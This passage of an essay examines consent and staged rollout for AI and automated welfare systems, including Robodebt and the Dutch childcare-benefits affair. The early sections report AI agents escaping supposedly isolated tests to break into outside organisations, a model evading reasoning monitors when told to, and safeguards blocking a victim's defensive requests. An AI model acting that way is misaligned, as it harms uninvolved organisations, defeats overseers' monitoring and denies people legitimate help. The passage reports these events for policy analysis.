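The first testers could partly represent these people, because OpenAI chose organisations that protect critical infrastructure. A water company knows how an attack would affect its customers and has good reason to prevent one. But it was also testing a tool it might want to use, and its customers couldn't object to it representing them if they didn't know it was a tester. Paying users were in a stronger position. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI's chief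 executive apologised to subscribers who were still waiting for Astra, and the company offered to reset their usage limits as compensation.

The general release also came too soon after the first one for the company to learn much about rare harms. OpenAI set no such date for wider access to the advanced cyber capabilities, and planned to watch the first group before expanding it. Its main evidence came from tests before release. In one set of tests, which used people's tricks for getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at Astra's refusal rate, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI's other safeguards detect misuse and can block an account.

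OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in the reasoning it writes down as it works, which the company monitors. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of later behaviour if a model can hide some of its reasoning. On the day of release, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged remaining uncertainty about how a new model behaves once people can use it.

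### Tests that harmed outsiders

Premise 2 is that an early stage exposes few people to limited harm, and a test inside a company is supposed to expose nobody outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two other models when AI agents running on them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

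Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had also broken into three organisations during tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had configured the tests wrongly and that the incidents dated back to April. None of the organisations had agreed to be part of a test.

The benefits program can run silently because it only produces flags, which have no effect while they stay in a locked file. An AI agent takes actions, so if it can get out of its test environment, the test has consequences even if the company intended none. People outside OpenAI noticed the July attack before the company knew that its agents had caused it, so OpenAI could not have relied on its own monitoring to stop the test in time.

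The incidents were endurable in Bostrom's sense, and OpenAI learned from them much as Wildavsky would have expected. It built a test with decoys that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, although OpenAI ran the test itself and modelled it on a failure it already knew about. The response at Hugging Face also supports Wildavsky's claim that safety and harm come from the same things. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

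The damage stayed limited, which matters for the ruin argument, but nobody had proved in advance that it would. A more capable model in the same badly isolated environment might have done much more harm before anyone noticed. The strictest gate for an ordinary model comes before the company publishes its weights, but a model that might escape from its test also needs a gate before testing or even training begins. OpenAI moved in this direction in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which announced work on stronger safeguards across all stages of training.

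Asking the people at risk is hard at such an early gate. OpenAI couldn't have asked Hugging Face for consent, because nobody expected the agents to go there. A public authority could represent everyone who might be harmed, require proof that the test environment is isolated, and make the company pay for any damage outside it.

### Public input into general-purpose AI

If a system could harm everyone, the all-affected principle would include the whole world. Organisers can then skip the search for affected people, but they still have to find a way for eight billion people to have a say. So far, companies have mostly asked about a thousand people at a time.

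In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles, and the experiment let members of the public write one. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 rules on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers selected proposals with broad support across different groups of voters, turned them into principles and trained a model on them.

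About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the experiment to Claude 3's constitution, so the participants had some influence on a real product, though no say in whether Anthropic should release it.

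In 2023, OpenAI funded ten experiments in democratic input with grants of $100,000 each. In August 2025, it published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests. The company compared their views with its *Model Spec*, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages where participants disagreed and declined to change others, which made the process consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

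Citizens' assemblies take more time and can deal with wider questions. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI and make recommendations for European policy. Members hear from experts, question them and discuss what they have heard, so their opinions are usually better informed than survey answers. The Belgian panel could recommend rules for AI in general but had no say over any particular model.

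The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the proposal, the ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100,000 people have signed since.

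| Initiative | Who takes part | What it governs | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | A model's values | Advice |
| OpenAI's survey | Over 1,000 people from several countries | A model's values | Advice |
| Belgian citizens' panel | 60 residents of Belgium | Public policy | Advice |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "The public", not defined further | Whether to develop it | Collective consent, if governments adopted it |

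Under the statement's proposal, the ban would continue until people had approved, so silence would count as refusal. But the statement doesn't specify whose agreement would count or how large a majority would be enough. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The result suggests that the public hadn't consented at the time, at least in the United States. But a poll can't show what people would decide after hearing the arguments, and the institute was campaigning for the ban.

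Wildavsky would probably have called the first condition "trial without error", since it may be impossible to prove that a system is safe before anyone has built it. Supporters can answer that researchers may learn a lot from weaker systems and from theory, as the physicists did in 1945. If this is not enough for a consensus, the ban would remain, which is the outcome the ruin argument supports.

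### Whether lay people can judge tail risks

A *tail risk* is a very unlikely but very large loss. Critics doubt that a lay panel can judge such risks. Most people have little sense of the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million, although the first is a hundred times as likely. They may also worry more about a danger they have seen in a film than about one that is harder to imagine.

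Experts have a similar problem, because they can't count disasters that have never happened. Bostrom suspects that people's collective sense of fear is badly calibrated for existential risks, and his reasoning doesn't exempt experts. Organisers can also make small probabilities easier to compare by converting them into expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, and a one in a million chance means 8,000. Panel members might reasonably think extinction is worse than these figures suggest, because it would also prevent all future generations from living.

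Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate tasks. A panel could decide how large a risk it would accept for the expected benefits, and experts could estimate the actual risk. Suppose the panel sets a limit of one in a million, and three independent teams put the risk at one in ten million, one in 100,000 and one in 100. Deployment does not go ahead, because two estimates exceed the limit and the experts disagree widely. Setting the limit is a decision about values, which the panel can make without knowing which team is right. The statement's two conditions similarly divide the work between scientists and the public.

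This division is never perfect. Whoever writes the panel's briefing can make the benefits sound certain and the dangers far-fetched, and a company that pays for the process has a reason to do so. Experts also make value judgements, for example when they decide which disasters to include in their estimate. The panel could choose some of its own experts and hear from critics of the technology, but its members would still depend on other people for their facts. OpenAI's leaders also depend on experts, and they have much more money at stake than the panel's members do.

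### Consent across borders

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI were all American, although Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. Their agreement to a risky release would not have covered people in Kenya or Brazil. Governments impose some risks on foreigners, for instance by allowing factories that pollute neighbouring countries' air. But polluters can sometimes pay compensation, and nobody could compensate Kenyans for a disaster that ruined every country.

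If each country decides for itself whether to launch a system that affects everyone, the most optimistic country determines the outcome. Suppose ten countries could launch a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. At least one will launch it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Bostrom and other philosophers later called this the *unilateralist's curse*. Requiring all ten to agree would nearly eliminate such mistakes but, as with gene drives, would let any one government block the release.

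A country's refusal also has less effect than its consent. If Brazil bans a system and another country launches it, Brazilians still face the danger. Bostrom argues that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. His argument supports action to stop a dangerous project abroad, but it doesn't justify starting one.

An assembly could include people from all over the world. Organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lottery so that the group roughly matched the world's population. A similar assembly on AI would give people in countries without any large AI company a place in the discussion, but its unelected members couldn't bind their governments.

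Governments have authority to accept obligations for their countries, so a treaty could require developers to get approval from an international body before they train or release the most dangerous systems. It could also require that body to consult a global assembly before deciding. Many governments don't represent their people well, and powerful states could refuse to sign. Even so, a treaty would let countries that develop no advanced AI take part in decisions about a risk they can't avoid.

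## Errors that are hard to attribute

Unlike a global disaster, which would be impossible to overlook, smaller harms can go on for years because nobody connects them with the system that causes them. Officials at a gate then see no reason to stop the deployment. Premise 4, that people can trace the harms to the system, can therefore fail even when a system does a lot of damage.

### Why people miss the cause

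Some harms are visible only in statistics. Families in the benefits city were losing their homes before the program began, so an eviction caused by the program looks like any other. A caseworker could study a family's file closely and still not know whether the landlord would have ended the lease anyway. Detecting the extra evictions requires comparing many families with and without the program.

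Other harms appear much later. After an eviction, a family moves in with relatives, the daughter changes schools, and two years later she fails her exams. By then the city has replaced the program with a newer version, the caseworker has left, and nobody would think to look for the cause in an old benefit application.

Harm can also spread over many systems and people. Suppose one system wrongly flags a family, which delays their rent. The bank's software lowers their credit score because of the missed payment, and a letting agent's screening program then rejects them for their next flat. Each of the three operators can truthfully say that its system made only a small difference.

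Sometimes the victims can't see the harm. If the city also used its program to choose which households to invite to claim a heating allowance, a family it passed over would get no letter and so wouldn't know to complain. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) reports that, similarly, the Dutch government did not automatically tell people when SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, flagged them. They could ask to see a register of flags, but not the reasons. One possible reason was low water use, which might mean that a claimant was secretly living elsewhere or that the meter was broken.

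A larger pilot helps with the extra evictions but not with the failed exams, which happen after the pilot ends. Following families for longer would catch the failed exams, but wouldn't reveal the allowance they missed.

### A harm that rises from 2.0% to 2.5%

Suppose 2.0% of households on housing benefit lose their home each year without the program and 2.5% do with it. In a city with 40,000 such households, the program would cause 200 extra evictions a year.

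To find this out, the city could compare a group of households that the program screens with a group that it doesn't. Chance alone will make the two groups differ a little. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% *power*. The number of households they need in each group is then about

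(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.005² ≈ 13,800.

The first bracket contains the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and 0.005 is the difference the city wants to detect. Because the formula squares that difference, detecting a harm half as large takes roughly four times as many households.

Two groups of 13,800 would include more than two thirds of the city's households. If the city instead compared its pilot district of 4,000 households with another district of the same size, it would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the extra evictions. Even this is optimistic, because two districts also differ in rents and landlords. The rule of three doesn't apply here either, because it is for pilots in which nobody comes to harm, and about 100 of these 4,000 households would lose their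 homes.

Suppose the city runs a large enough study, and everyone accepts its finding that of every 25 evictions among screened households, 20 would have happened anyway and the program caused 5. One of the evicted families sues for compensation. If the family knows nothing else about its own case, the chance that the program caused its eviction is 5 in 25, or 20%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that a cause is more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50%. All 1,000 evicted families could therefore lose in court, even though the program caused 200 of the evictions.

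| Eviction rate with the program (2.0% without it) | Households needed in each group | Chance that the program caused a given eviction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 315,000 | 5% |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 20% |
| 3.0% | 3,800 | 33% |
| 4.0% | 1,100 | 50% |
| 6.0% | 370 | 67% |

A family relying on statistics alone can meet the courts' threshold only if the system more than doubled the risk. A pilot with about 1,100 households in each group would probably detect a harm of that size. The small increases in risk that a pilot is likely to miss are therefore also the hardest for a family to prove in court.

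The 20% figure is correct only if the program prevents no evictions. If it does prevent some, for example by speeding up other families' payments, it must cause more evictions than the net increase. If it saves 0.5% of households from eviction, the rate would have been 1.5% without the evictions it causes. It must therefore cause 1.0% to reach 2.5%, and the chance that it caused a given eviction rises to 40%. Evidence about a single family can change that chance much more. A family has a strong case if a log shows that the program wrongly delayed the rent by ten weeks and the landlord's letter gives the arrears as the reason for ending the lease, but almost none if the program never flagged it.

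### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a formula, not machine learning. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the government took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the government demanded money back unless the person showed that they had not under-reported their income.

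Suppose a student earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and received benefits for the other half. Her average income over the year is $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. If she can't find her old payslips, she owes the government money even though she reported her income correctly.

The early stages of Robodebt showed much of what was wrong with it. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, found in 2014 that more than 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that legislation.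 A pilot in mid-2015 covered 1,000 people and then another 1,600. The scheme relied on people to correct its mistakes, but about 60% of those in the pilot did not respond, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Staff drafted a report on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

The department launched a separate online system in July 2016 without dealing with what the pilot had found. The government had previously checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports.

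Affected people and caseworkers identified the fault early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to calculate debts properly. Public complaints grew that December, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, objected to averaging and to making recipients disprove their debts. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging for everyone else.

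A national ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled him. The government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that the practice broke social security law. This was almost three years after the public complaints and about five years after the department's own analysis.

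In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved a compensation settlement in June 2026, put the unlawful demands on about 433,000 people at no less than $1.763 billion. The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The wrong debts were easy to trace, since each arrived in a letter from the department and payslips could disprove it. They are better evidence against premise 6 than premise 4, because people explained what was wrong and officials went on regardless. Premise 4 failed for the debts' later effects on people. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. The responsible agency could not say how many, and the commission accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could reliably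 collect such figures. People who receive benefits may already be ill, in debt or in crisis, so even a full count of suicides among them would not show which ones the scheme caused.

The department tried to treat vulnerable people differently by marking their files. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that staff applied these markers inconsistently and that the markers often lapsed. So someone looking for a link between the scheme and an illness might find no sign of the illness in the file.

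### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office stopped their childcare benefit and ordered them to repay all they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. A member of the parliamentary inquiry told the Dutch lower house about letters demanding 125,000 euros at short notice.

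The tax office also used a self-learning model that scored applications for risk, so that staff could check those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious outside the model, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), and parents lost their benefits without being told why. A mother given no reason can't know whether a form, an official or a score led to the decision, and she can't know that other parents with dual nationality received the same letter.

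The model was only one of several causes of the harm in the Netherlands, whereas in Robodebt the formula itself produced the debt. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry into how the government fought fraud, blames all three branches of the state. Parliament passed laws that punished mistakes as if they were fraud. Government agencies shared unsubstantiated risk scores. Administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and still gave people no protection. Even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents with small mistakes into this process, and some parents would have been ruined without any model, so the totals don't show how much of the damage came from the scores.

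The inquiry's summary describes no trial stage after which officials could have stopped. The nearest equivalent was the appeals, which showed the courts what was happening to families. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but a parliamentary committee did not conclude until December 2020 that the state had done parents an "unprecedented injustice". According to NL Times, the tax office had treated parents as fraudsters over incorrect paperwork since 2012, so some had waited eight years for that recognition. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) describes them as powerless to fight back in the meantime.

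The government could return money, but parents had also lost homes and marriages, and social workers had taken more than 1,600 of their children into care. It is hard to know how many of these children would have stayed at home without the affair. Some families probably had other serious problems, which a sudden debt of tens of thousands of euros could have caused or worsened. A child's file might record conflict at home or unpaid rent without mentioning the tax office. The inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), said that the damage could not always be repaired, and that nothing could repair the feeling that the rule of law had not applied to you. Redress was slow even where it was possible. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that some victims welcomed the inquiry's findings but had yet to see any effect on their own lives.

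### What people notice when they compare cases

Affected people can sometimes see a pattern long before a statistical study could find it. Suppose eight families whose rent arrived late meet at a tenants' association in the benefits city, and five of them have two surnames, compared with one in ten applicants overall. If surnames had nothing to do with the delays, the chance of five or more such families among eight would be about one in 2,300. The association can find this strong clue in eight cases because its members know details about one another that nobody thought to analyse.

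But the families might have noticed other things they had in common, such as the same bank, the same branch office or a recent move. If there are 200 such features, each independent of the others and shared by one applicant in ten, the chance that at least one will produce a coincidence this striking is about 8%. The association might also meet in a neighbourhood where two surnames are common. The city should therefore take the clue seriously and test it on cases the association hasn't seen, which it could do in a day if it keeps good records.

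People can also blame the program for harm it did not cause. In the eviction example, all 1,000 families that lost their homes might suspect the program, and 800 of them would be wrong. Their suspicion would be reasonable, since each family knows that the city screened its application and that it was evicted. But if officials find that the first few complaints are mistaken, they may stop listening before they reach a correct one. Experts can make the opposite mistake by treating a lack of statistical proof as proof that the program is harmless. The dispute over bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that such questions can be hard to settle even after a pilot.

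Participants also tend to miss harm that happens out of sight. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 dissertation on welfare in Rotterdam, opens with a municipal committee meeting in December 2021. The committee discussed a "Black Book" of benefit recipients' bad experiences and invited five of them to speak. One woman described in detail how officials searched her home, down to the laundry basket. But she could say only that nobody knew what the city was doing with her data, and she demanded to see everything it held on her. Kersing notes that recipients are often unaware that municipalities collect and use their data, and that their experiences usually become known only after a critical report or a scandal.

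Meetings and complaint lines work well for problems such as a late payment or a rude letter, but a panel of affected people also needs records and comparisons from the city to learn that an offer was never made.

### Ways of finding the cause

The best way to detect a statistical harm is to keep a comparison group after full launch. The city could use the one application in ten that caseworkers process by hand to keep their skills, if it picks those applications at random. Each month, 300 applications would go to caseworkers and 2,700 through the program. If each application counts as one household, the city would need about two years to detect a rise in evictions from 2.0% to 2.5% with 80% power, and about 300 extra households would be evicted in that time.

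The city can act sooner if it measures an earlier step in the chain. If the program raises the share of families who wait over a month for their rent from 2% to 8%, about 200 families in each group are enough to detect the increase. The city could then stop the delays without knowing how many of them end in eviction.

For single cases, the most useful tool is a decision log that records which data the program used, what it produced, and what the caseworker did next and when. A log can turn a 20% chance that the program caused the harm into near certainty that it did or did not. Tijmen Wisman, who chaired one of the groups that took SyRI to court, wanted people to be able to see every use of their data for themselves. Logs must also be kept long enough to cover harms that appear late. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, but a landlord may take longer than that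 to end a lease. Keeping detailed logs for ten years would help with late harms but would also leave a lot of private information that could be stolen.

A log is of little use to people who don't know it exists, so the city should tell applicants when the program has flagged them and why. The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk models secret because it feared that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour, and a court in The Hague halted the system on 5 February 2020, partly because it was too opaque. The city could reduce the risk of fraud by telling each family only the reason that applied to it, after a caseworker has checked the case. Notice can also fail badly. Robodebt's letters told people about a discrepancy and then left them to prove their innocence. If most people don't answer, the agency should consider that the process may be at fault and should not treat their silence as an admission.

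A shared record of complaints would let people see that others have the same problem. Robodebt recipients repeatedly won tribunal cases, but each ruling changed only that person's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security, and that the agency tell its senior officials about them. If such decisions had been published at the time, a volunteer at a legal advice centre could have learned in March 2017 that the tribunal had already rejected income averaging.

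Shared reporting of AI harms is meant to do the same across organisations. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for reports of AI incidents, so that authorities in different countries can compare them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed standard reports of flaws in general-purpose AI and a way to pass each report to every developer whose system may have the same flaw. That would help where one fault causes harm through many products. But these schemes depend on somebody suspecting an AI system. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they have established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. If there is a 20% chance that the system caused each of 1,000 evictions, a provider could conclude that it has nothing to report. Authorities could close this gap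 by also requiring reports of unexplained changes in the overall rates of such outcomes.

### Who pays when the cause stays unknown

Even with good records, some victims will never be able to prove what happened to them. The law can reverse the burden of proof so that the operator has to show that its system was not the cause. This is fair where the operator holds all the evidence and could have kept better records. Robodebt instead made people disprove the government's claims, though they had far fewer records than it did.

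The European Commission proposed special rules on proof for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume the cause of harm when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but claimants must still show that this cause is likely. A family that could show only a 20% chance would fail this test. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not the loss of a flat because the rent came late.

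Suppose each of the 1,000 evicted families loses 5,000 euros. The program caused 200 of these losses, worth a million euros in total, but nobody knows which ones.

| Rule | Each family gets | The city pays |
|---|---|---|
| The family must prove the cause | Nothing | Nothing |
| The city must disprove the cause | 5,000 euros | 5 million euros |
| The city pays in proportion to the chance | 1,000 euros | 1 million euros |

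Under the usual rule, the city has no financial reason to fix the program. If the city must instead prove that the program didn't cause the losses, it pays five times the damage it did, and might abandon a program that helps more people than it harms. Under proportional payment, the city pays the right total, but the 200 families that the program harmed get only a fifth of what they lost, while the other 800 get money for losses the program didn't cause. Proportional payment also requires that somebody has already measured the rise from 2.0% to 2.5%.

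Some compensation schemes don't require proof of cause in each case. Since the late 1980s, the United States has paid for certain injuries that appear within a set time after a vaccination, unless there is evidence of another cause. A tax on vaccines funds the payments. Such a scheme needs a list of injuries that experts accept as plausible effects, and a new AI system may not have one yet.

The Robodebt settlement applies different standards to different claims. People from whom the government recovered money they didn't owe can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without showing any further loss. Those who paid nothing, or no more than their corrected debt, can get $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives who became mentally ill after a death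 can claim if the debt "materially contributed" to the death, so they needn't show that it was the only or main cause. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering.

The fixed payments should also come first. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the administrator expects to make them between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start the individually assessed payments in mid-2028. By then, some claimants will have waited more than ten years. The broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered, fewer than a third of those from whom the government had unlawfully demanded money. Some of the others may not have qualified, but some had probably moved, died or grown tired of letters from the government.

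The city in the benefits example could avoid much of this by paying for the error itself instead of its consequences. It might automatically pay 200 euros for every wrong flag that delays a family's rent. The log records the flag and the delay, so the family wouldn't have to apply or prove anything, and the city would save money by making fewer mistakes. A family that lost its flat would still need a way to claim more, because 200 euros is far too little. A household that the program never invited to claim a heating allowance would get nothing unless the city regularly checked a random sample of the people who weren't invited.
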